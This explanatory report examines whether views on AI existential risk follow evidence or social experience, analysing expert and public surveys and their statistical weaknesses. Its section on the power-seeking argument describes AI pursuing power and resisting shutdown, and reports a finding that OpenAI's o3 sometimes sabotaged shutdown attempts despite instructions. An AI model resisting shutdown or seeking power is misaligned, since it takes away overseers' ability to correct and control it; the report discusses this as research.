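# Expertise, social experience and what people believe about AI risk

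## The question and what would answer it

Researchers, forecasters and members of the public disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse or loss of control. Even computer scientists differ widely. Roman Yampolskiy, who writes on AI safety, has put the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the two men to show how far apart experts are, and reports a survey of 111 AI experts that aimed to find out why.

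There are two broad accounts of how people arrive at such different views. One is that they have studied the evidence and followed it. The other is that they picked up and kept a view through incidental social experience, such as a friend recommending a book or an invitation to a workshop. The question is which account better explains opinion among AI researchers, forecasters, people who work on AI safety and laypeople. The answer does not depend on whether AI is in fact dangerous, since either route can lead to a true or a false belief. The question applies to sceptics as much as to people who are worried. A researcher may dismiss the risk because of what she has read, or because everyone in her laboratory dismisses it.

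### The argument people are judging

The argument begins with the claim that companies will probably try to build systems that make and carry out long plans better than people can, because such systems would be worth a great deal of money. Researchers have not solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Training can produce a goal that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Very different goals also call for some of the same means, such as staying switched on or acquiring money and computing power, a tendency called instrumental convergence. 80,000 Hours, in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, gives the example of a person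 who wants to drive to another city and first needs fuel in the car. A very capable system with an unintended goal would therefore have reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off. If it succeeded, humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks this argument into six claims about the years to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant systems; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) this grows until humanity is permanently powerless; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied the six to get an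 overall probability. His estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, small differences in them change the result a lot. Someone who gives every step 82% ends up at about 30%. At 61% a step the result is about 5%, and at 32% it is about 0.1%. Two people can read the same pages, both find every step more likely than not, and still reach answers that differ sixfold.

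A person can also know the argument well and reject it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that its defenders must show more than that power would be useful to an AI agent. They must show that the agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contains a similar objection to the step from self-preservation to catastrophic resistance to shutdown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much about an agent whose final goals are unknown, unless the agent has a good chance of near-absolute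 power. Advocates answer partly with experiments. 80,000 Hours cites a finding by Palisade Research, which tests AI models, that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down even when instructed to allow them.

A researcher who recognises the term "instrumental convergence" has encountered the argument but may not accept it, so a study has to measure familiarity and acceptance separately.

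### Three kinds of competence

Headlines about what "experts" believe don't distinguish between kinds of knowledge that often belong to different people. Technical expertise is knowledge of how to build and train AI systems, demonstrated through research or engineering work. Familiarity with AI safety is knowledge of the arguments and research on how advanced AI might cause catastrophe.

Field's questionnaire shows how to measure these separately. It asked respondents to rate their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. The machine learning ideas ranged from the very common (machine learning algorithms) to the specialised (Markov random fields). The safety ideas ranged from the alignment problem to "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Almost everyone knew logistic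 regression, a standard statistical method, while 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. These are self-ratings rather than test scores. Still, an engineer with ten years of experience can plainly be a beginner in the safety literature, and the reverse happens too.

Forecasting is a different skill. Superforecasters have a measured record of accurately predicting world events, usually without special knowledge of AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with superforecasters and subject experts, and it later checked their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, especially the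 superforecasters.

Superforecasters have also built their records on short-term predictions, as the institute acknowledged in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Nobody has a record of predicting whether humanity survives a new technology. A good forecaster can bring the discipline of considering how often dramatic predictions come true, which engineers and safety researchers don't necessarily have. It is unclear how much that discipline helps in predicting an event without close precedent.

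### Three things a survey can measure

A survey may measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, how concerned they feel, or how much priority they think society should give the problem. Answers about one of these are poor substitutes for answers about another.

An estimate of AI risk needs to specify an event and a date by which it would happen. Carlsmith's figure covers only risk from systems that seek power, up to 2070. The same person might give a higher number for any AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a much lower one for extinction alone. Even careful estimates are uncertain. Carlsmith called his own "highly-unstable" and doubled it in about a year.

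Concern has no such fixed reference point, so two people who both put the risk at 5% may report very different levels of concern, depending on how often they think about the subject and how readily they worry in general.

How high a priority people give AI risk also depends on what else they think needs doing and whether they think anything would help. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that ranks AI risk among the most pressing problems, argues separately that work on it is neglected and tractable. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% may rank it first, since 1% of eight billion lives is eighty million, while someone who puts it at 20% may rank it low because they think nothing can be done.

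Field borrows a related distinction from Yampolskiy, between technical objections ("we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly") and priority objections ("AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about"). The survey defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Even within a single sample, the measures differ. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

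### Why the choice is not a clean one

People acquire expertise through social experience. A doctoral student who learns machine learning from a supervisor and colleagues also picks up a sense of which worries serious people have. She will probably come to regard talk of extinction as science fiction if her group does, and to take it seriously if her group works on alignment. A survey would count either view as expert opinion.

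How a person came across an idea and why she still holds it are separate questions. If she found the idea in a book a friend lent her, the book may contain good arguments, and the friend may have lent it for that reason. It helps to ask whether she would hold the view if she had never met the friend, and whether she would hold it if the book's arguments had been visibly worse. If the answer to both is no, chance explains how she came across the idea and reasoning explains why she believes it.

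The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *When should we argue* (2026) holds that people can be reasoned out of positions they were not reasoned into, contrary to the common saying, because nothing suggests that mental states respond to only one kind of cause. Someone may adopt a view through a friendship and later hold it because of evidence. A person who reached a view through study may also keep it after the evidence no longer supports it, because their job and friendships have come to depend on it.

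Other people's opinions can also influence a person in two ways. Informational influence is changing one's mind because one takes others' opinions as evidence, as most patients do with their doctors. Normative influence is changing one's mind, or only what one says, to fit in. Informational influence can be sensible, but from outside it may look just like normative influence.

### One reader, several explanations

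Ruth, a hypothetical hospital statistician, had given AI little thought until a colleague lent her a book about its dangers. She finished it, accepted an invitation to a weekend workshop, and now puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 30%.

The obvious explanation is a learning effect, a change of belief that comes from meeting arguments or evidence. If Ruth would have said 3% before reading the book, and would still say 3% had she never opened it, then the book changed her mind, rightly or wrongly. But suppose the colleague lent copies to ten people. Seven gave up after a chapter or two, and of the three who finished, only Ruth wanted to spend a weekend on the subject. Then there could also be a selection effect, a pattern that arises because people who already lean one way are the ones who study, attend, stay or answer. A survey at the workshop would find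 people who know a lot about AI safety and worry a lot about AI, even if the book had never changed anyone's mind. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a forum post, quotes a longer version of this point, in which doubters drop out at every round of argument until mostly believers remain. The two effects can also occur together. The book may have changed Ruth's mind a lot, but only because she was the kind of reader it could persuade.

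At least six explanations fit her case, and each would leave a different trace.

1. The arguments persuaded her. She could then restate them and the best objection to them, and her figure would fall if she came to think one step weak, perhaps after reading Thorstad. The firmest test would be to hand out the book by lottery and compare the people who got it with those who did not.
2. She took the opinions of the people at the workshop as evidence. Her figure would then have risen when she heard theirs, even with no argument attached, and it would drop if she learned that equally well-informed people elsewhere disagree.
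3. She wanted to fit in. In that case an anonymous questionnaire should get a lower number out of her than a conversation over dinner at the workshop, and her view should fade if she loses touch with the group.
4. She leaned that way already. Only an answer from before she opened the book could show this.
5. The news moved her. AI systems improved while she was reading, and a colleague who never saw the book may have raised his estimate just as far.
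6. She had no estimate until someone asked for one, and 30% is her way of saying "quite possible". The same question a month later, or in another format, would then bring a very different number.

The same six explanations also fit a person who puts the risk at 0.1%, if the book they read was sceptical and nobody at their workplace takes the subject seriously.

### What each hypothesis predicts

A survey that measures each person once cannot show on its own whether Ruth's knowledge came before her worry or after it. An experiment that randomly assigns what people read can, but most last only minutes and reveal little about a view that took a year to form. Long debates allow weeks of study, but the organisers usually pick participants who already hold firm views and may have met the main arguments long before.

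The study hypothesis also does not predict whether learning will raise or lower a person's estimate of the risk. Technical expertise might lower it while familiarity with AI safety raises it, and both changes would count as learning. A debate that ends in stalemate is weak evidence by itself, because it could happen if people follow their friends or if both sides had finished learning before it began. The predictions below are therefore tendencies, and a single result will seldom decide between the rows.

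| Hypothesis | Surveys | Experiments | Long debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People follow the evidence and arguments they have studied | Opinion tracks knowledge, even among people with similar friends and employers | Strong arguments move randomly chosen readers more than weak ones do, and the change lasts | Opponents move closer and can name the arguments that moved them |
| People follow the company they keep | Opinion tracks friends, workplace and community more closely than it tracks knowledge | News of what peers think moves people without any argument; the quality of an argument makes little difference | Each side stays near its own group, and shifts when trusted peers shift |
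| People who already lean one way are the ones who study and stay | Knowledge and opinion go together, but the opinion came first | The gap between readers and non-readers shrinks or vanishes when a lottery decides who reads | Little movement, and those who drop out differ from those who remain |

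## Whether AI researchers who know more worry more

AI researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI tend to give a somewhat higher probability of catastrophe than those who have thought little about them. Seniority in the field makes little difference. Both findings come from surveys that each person answered only once, so they don't show whether thinking about these effects caused the worry or resulted from it.

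### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the third survey, from October 2023. AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of six leading venues, and 2,778 answered, or 15% of those with a working address. Of these, 1,321 chosen at random estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because about a quarter of the group gave figures of roughly 20% or more.

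These numbers had hardly changed since the previous round in 2022, when the median was also 5% and the mean was 15.7%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, and the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their risk estimates stayed about the same despite this news, which counts a little against the idea that researchers simply follow the headlines. But the extinction question had no deadline, so researchers could expect such machines sooner without thinking extinction more likely.

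Grace and colleagues also asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% on the extinction question, while those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave 5%. This is a rough measure of familiarity with AI safety, since someone can think about a subject a lot without reading anything on it. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about the risk because they are already concerned.

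The preprint's appendix also reports a much larger difference, which deserves less trust. In that comparison, 71% of people who had thought a lot and 34% of people who had thought little gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of more than 10%. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, but the next table lists a median of 5% for both groups. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the whole sample, of whom 38% gave at least 10%. Both figures could be right only if about 3% of the roughly 970 remaining respondents gave at least 10%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and 9% against 5% is the safer comparison.

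Other signs of expertise predicted little. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. Researchers in industry and in universities had the same median on the extinction question, 5%. But people with a first degree from Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. Where someone studied as an undergraduate is a poor guide to how much they know about AI safety, yet it was associated with as large a difference as having thought hard about the subject. The regional difference could reflect what respondents' teachers and colleagues believe, or how they read the question. Neither difference appears in the medians for "extremely bad" outcomes, which were 5% for every group.

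AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the same extinction question, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

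The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. Across the three versions of the extinction question that AI Impacts used in 2023, about 47% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%. In the fourth round the share was 51%, and the pooled mean had risen by less than two points, to 18.2%. The response rate had also fallen from 15% to 10%, and AI Impacts did not follow the same people between rounds, so a change this small could come from a change in who answered.

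The fourth round probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. It's hard to say which way this biases the result, because company researchers see the newest systems first but also have a financial interest in the systems being safe.

### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different versions of the extinction question in 2023, so differences between the answers should come mostly from the wording. In a more general question, they asked everyone to suppose that machines better and cheaper than human workers at every task will exist, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

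| What people estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

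The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the people who read about loss of control gave higher numbers, perhaps because a description of how something might happen makes it easier to imagine. Assuming that very capable machines will exist should, if anything, make a catastrophe more likely, but the mean in the last row is only a little over half of the mean in the first. The question format probably explains much of this. Someone who would type 50% into an empty box has to take those points away from four other outcomes when all five are listed.

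Examples can change people's estimates even more. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers' estimates would drop so far, partly because researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher numbers. That is a weak reason if those researchers had thought more about the risks because they were already worried.

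A bigger change is to ask people what worries them most instead of asking for a probability. University College London researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers this as an open question. Existential risk only appears in the answers when it is someone's biggest worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and thinks fake videos are already harming elections will answer "misinformation", and will then look like someone who doesn't believe in existential risk.

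When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked lower, also behind authoritarian control, inequality and biased decisions. But more than 30% thought each scenario on the list, including this one, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

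A small survey by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 shows the same pattern within one sample. According to Playtech's Romanian report on it, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most of the 103 AI researchers saw the main dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society. Yet 64% also found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. It would therefore be accurate to report either that researchers are worried about human misuse or that they are worried about runaway AI.

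Comparing two groups helps show whether knowledge predicts concern only if both groups answered the same question. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean answer among the same researchers was 9% for one question and 16% for another, a gap about as large as many of the differences people attribute to expertise.

### Who answers, and who pays

In each of these surveys, most of the invited researchers did not take part. If those who were more concerned were also more likely to reply, the results would overstate concern, and the bias would not have to be extreme to matter. Suppose 30% of invited researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and they were twice as likely as the others to reply. They would then make up 46% of respondents, which is about what AI Impacts found in 2023.

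AI Impacts described the survey's subject vaguely in its invitations so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they responded. It offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. It also found that most groups of researchers it compared responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the make-up of the sample, but nobody knows the opinions of the people who did not reply.

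Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, opened the 2023 survey, read through the questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If he is right, the questions could raise the survey's risk estimates in two ways, by suggesting a danger to people who had not considered it and by driving away people who find the premise silly. His own refusal is an example of the second. A vague invitation can't prevent such refusals, because people who accept it still see the questions before they finish.

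Critics can also point out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports a good deal of work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. A funder's interest could influence the choice of questions, the sample or the analysis, but outsiders can inspect all three. AI Impacts published the full questionnaire and registered its analysis plan in advance, and the study later passed peer review. This makes it hard to argue that anyone tampered with the results, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint about the questions themselves.

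Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is, and accepts that a terse write-up of the 2022 survey may have contributed. Randomly varying the wording is probably the best defence, because it shows how much the wording matters, and the median stays at 5% or 10% in every version. But every version mentions extinction, so the results can't show what people would have said without the prompt.

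Other researchers asked a different question and also found considerable concern. In their 2022 survey of people who publish in computational linguistics, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The response rate was only about 5%, so this survey has the same weakness to a greater degree. But its result makes it less likely that the concern comes only from AI Impacts' wording.

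### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field goes further than AI Impacts and argues that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing alignment research than from disagreeing with it. If this were right, people who knew more about the research would tend to worry more, and teaching people about it would raise their concern.

To test this, Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and some safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study. The roughly 10% who replied rated how well they knew the eight machine learning and AI safety concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements, which Field drew from Vael Gates's interviews with AI experts.

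Many respondents were unfamiliar with the safety concepts. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people). Field's abstract understates how many knew about instrumental convergence. It says that only 21% "had heard of" the concept, but that is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Since 63% had at most heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little.

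Field finds two viewpoints in the answers. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The evidence for these clusters is a set of correlations between answers, which shows that certain opinions go together but not that researchers form two camps. The same correlations would appear if researchers were spread evenly from relaxed to worried.

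The group averages also fit this account less well than one would expect. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.71 on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, while academics averaged 3.35 and industry researchers 3.36. The groups therefore differed little on a belief that is supposed to be central to the "agent" view. They differed much more on whether catastrophic risks are overstated (1.57 for safety researchers, 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry) and on whether existing methods can produce AGI, which safety researchers found more likely. Many academics may accept that an advanced AI would resist being turned off but doubt that anyone will build one soon.

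The main evidence that unfamiliarity matters is a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. This means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.05 and −0.40. Four safety concepts and nine statements also make 36 pairs, and about two of them would pass the usual significance test by luck even if there were no relationship. Field nevertheless writes in the conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower assessments of risk.

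Some of the correlation may come from a few people. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7), which suggests that there were only seven of them. The shares Field gives for each career also fit a total of 86 people, not 111. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship, so they had probably met many of the same ideas among similar people.

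The seven safety researchers could have a large effect on the results. Field reports that 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. If 23% of 86 people were familiar with it, that is about 20 people, and three of them agreed. None of the safety researchers can have agreed, because their average on this statement was too low. If all seven were among the 20, then three of the remaining 13 agreed, or 23%. The gap would then shrink from 26 percentage points to 18, and it would depend on the answers of three people.

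A sceptic could use the same kind of argument to claim that worry comes from not understanding the technology, since Field found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning. Many researchers seem to believe this. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. But a weak correlation is not enough to show that either the worried or the sceptical are confused.

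Some sceptics know the arguments and have reasons for rejecting them. One of Field's respondents complained that the assigned reading extrapolated naively from a trend, and pointed out that the same reasoning about computer chips would eventually require impossibly small transistors. Other researchers accept part of the argument but don't make the problem a priority. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". After reading it, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

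Field's survey also included a reading experiment, which is a more direct test because the software assigned the texts at random. Participants read a passage by Russell about alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, an ordinary *WIRED* article on AI that avoided existential risk. They rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the *WIRED* article.

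Field takes this as a sign that people hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. The result also fits poorly with the claim that sceptics mostly lack familiarity, because reading about alignment should then have helped. But the experiment was too small to support either conclusion. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text. A comparison between two groups of this size will usually detect a difference only if it is large, around 0.8 of a standard deviation, which here means about one step on the five-point scale. Asking people before and after they read makes smaller differences somewhat easier to detect. Five minutes with an excerpt also teaches little about AI safety, and few people would expect an expert to change her mind that quickly.

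### People who work on AI safety

People who work on AI safety know the arguments best, and they are usually more worried. In Field's survey, safety researchers on average came close to strongly disagreeing that we can always turn AI off, while academics and industry researchers averaged nearer the middle of the scale. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, existential risk specialists gave a slightly higher median probability than AI experts that AI would cause extinction by 2100 (4.75% compared with 3%), though there were only 15 specialists.

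Interviews produce far higher figures. Palisade Research has filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the first twelve. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%. Palisade approached people through its own contacts. It acknowledges that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say and that safety team members are over-represented.

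Such figures don't show that learning about AI safety makes people worried. Hardly anyone takes a job preventing a disaster they consider impossible. This is the same selection effect as at Ruth's workshop, and it would make safety researchers more worried than average even if their studies had changed nobody's mind. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, so he could also drop out of the sample if he stopped believing the work helps.

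Once someone works in AI safety, it becomes harder to tell why they still believe AI is dangerous. They read more of the evidence than almost anyone, but they also spend their days with colleagues who share their view, and their salary depends on the problem being real. An engineer at the same company working to make the models more capable has the opposite incentives. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages viewers of her interview to be suspicious, because the company pays her.

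A better study would ask all applicants to a safety fellowship, including those who are rejected, to estimate the risk from AI when they apply and again a year or two later. If applicants who only just got in became more worried than those who only just missed out, something about the fellowship changed their minds. Researchers would need to ask further questions to find out whether it was the reading or the people they met.

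### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". This is good evidence that concern inside the companies goes well beyond a few people who resign in public. Signing such a letter can annoy an employer, so most signatories probably meant it.

The letter can't show how common the view is among the staff. The 1,100 signers are 22% of the people who had the chance to sign if there were 5,000 of them, but about 2% if there were 50,000. The signatures also don't distinguish staff who disagreed from staff who never saw the letter, or show how likely each signer thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign, as could a person who mainly fears cyberattacks or unemployment.

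We also can't learn much from the letter about how people came to be worried. An employee may have signed because of something she saw while testing a model, or because three people on her team had already signed. The companies employ lawyers and sales staff as well as engineers, so a count of signatures doesn't measure expertise either. We would learn a good deal more from an anonymous poll of everyone at the same companies, with questions about their work, their familiarity with AI safety and their closest colleagues' opinions.

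## How the public's views compare with those of experts

Americans worry far more about AI than the people who build and study it do. Knowledge may not be the reason, since experts chose to work on AI and may have been less worried to begin with. Most of the questions on which the two groups differ are also about jobs and daily life rather than catastrophe.

### Pew's study of the public and experts

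In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked both groups the same questions for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. In August 2024 they surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel that Pew recruits from randomly chosen home addresses. They weighted the answers to match the population on sex, race, education, party and other traits.

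A comparable sample of experts is harder to find because nobody keeps a register of them. McClain and colleagues listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, searched for the email addresses of those in the United States, and asked each person to confirm that they lived there and worked on AI or a related subject. By the end of October, 1,013 had answered. Pew had no reliable figures on the whole population of AI experts, so it could not weight their answers, which represent only the people who gave them. Because the conferences also covered business, policy, social science and ethics, some of these experts may know little about how to build and train an AI system.

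| Answers in 2024 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
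| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect job losses among truck drivers, even though the public was much more pessimistic about jobs overall. If the two groups differed only in general optimism, the public would have been more pessimistic about every occupation. The experts were probably drawing on something they knew about self-driving vehicles, though they may turn out to be wrong.

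The public and experts hold similar views on regulation and on the honesty of information. Similar shares also want more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and only about one in ten in each group expect AI to be good for elections. So the experts' enthusiasm doesn't come from a belief that AI is harmless or that companies will look after everyone.

Some of the gap could come from the high share of men in the expert survey. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall expert figure was 56%, so about three quarters of the respondents must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would be about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

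Career choice is harder to correct for, because someone who thinks AI is bad for the country is unlikely to spend years writing papers about it. The same selection effect works in the opposite direction among AI safety researchers, since people who worry about AI are more likely to join that field. People whose careers depend on AI also have good reason to expect it to benefit them.

Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in industry. The two groups had similar confidence in government. Academics and industry researchers presumably have much the same technical knowledge, so this difference probably has more to do with colleagues, salaries or their reasons for choosing one kind of employer. It also seems limited to views about companies,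 because AI Impacts found the same median estimate of extinction risk in both groups.

### Worried about what?

McClain and colleagues asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. The answers don't measure how likely people think extinction is. An engineer can be excited about AI in daily life and still put the chance of extinction at 10%. A bookkeeper can be very concerned because she expects to lose her job, without ever having thought about extinction.

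Experts can take the risk of catastrophe seriously without being more concerned than excited about AI, and many must do so. Of the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' main extinction question in 2023, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%, while only 15% of Pew's experts were more concerned than excited. If the two samples held the same views, at least 32% of experts would put the risk at 10% or more without being more concerned than excited. The true share could be quite different, because the surveys sampled different people and AI Impacts surveyed researchers worldwide at more technical venues.

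Members of the public more often think AI is bad for society without seeing a high risk of human extinction than the reverse. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 American adults between 9 and 13 October 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% said AI was bad for society and 33% saw a high risk that its growth would lead to human extinction, so at least 24% of respondents held the first view without the second. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing inequality (54%).

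The views of the public and experts would be easier to compare if someone asked both groups for the probability of extinction by a given date. Long forecasting studies have done this with smaller groups, but national polls mostly offer people words such as "concerned" or "moderate risk".

### What Americans think about extinction

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The question was about how much priority the risk should get, not how likely it is, and it was easy to agree with because voters didn't have to give up anything else they cared about.

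Two polls from April 2023 show how much the results depend on the question asked. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the two highest levels of concern. Eleven days later, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults how likely this was. It estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. About 4% considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction, fewer than chose any of the other four specific threats listed.

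Both results can be accurate. People may call themselves concerned about a possibility because they expect it to happen, or because it would be terrible if it did. Even when asked how likely something is, people may answer loosely if the question sets no deadline. In another poll, YouGov found that 44% of Americans considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, behind nuclear weapons (70%), world war (67%) and an act of God (62%). But 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Few of them can actually expect one, so people who answer "somewhat likely" probably often mean only that they can imagine the event.

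The newest polls give higher numbers. Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

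| Date | What pollsters asked about | Strong answer | Including milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 19% | 46% |
| November 2023 | The same | 18% | 43% |
| Mid-September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% (almost certain or significant) | 63% |
| End of September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% (very concerned) | 73% |
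| October 2026 | Risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 33% (high risk) | – |

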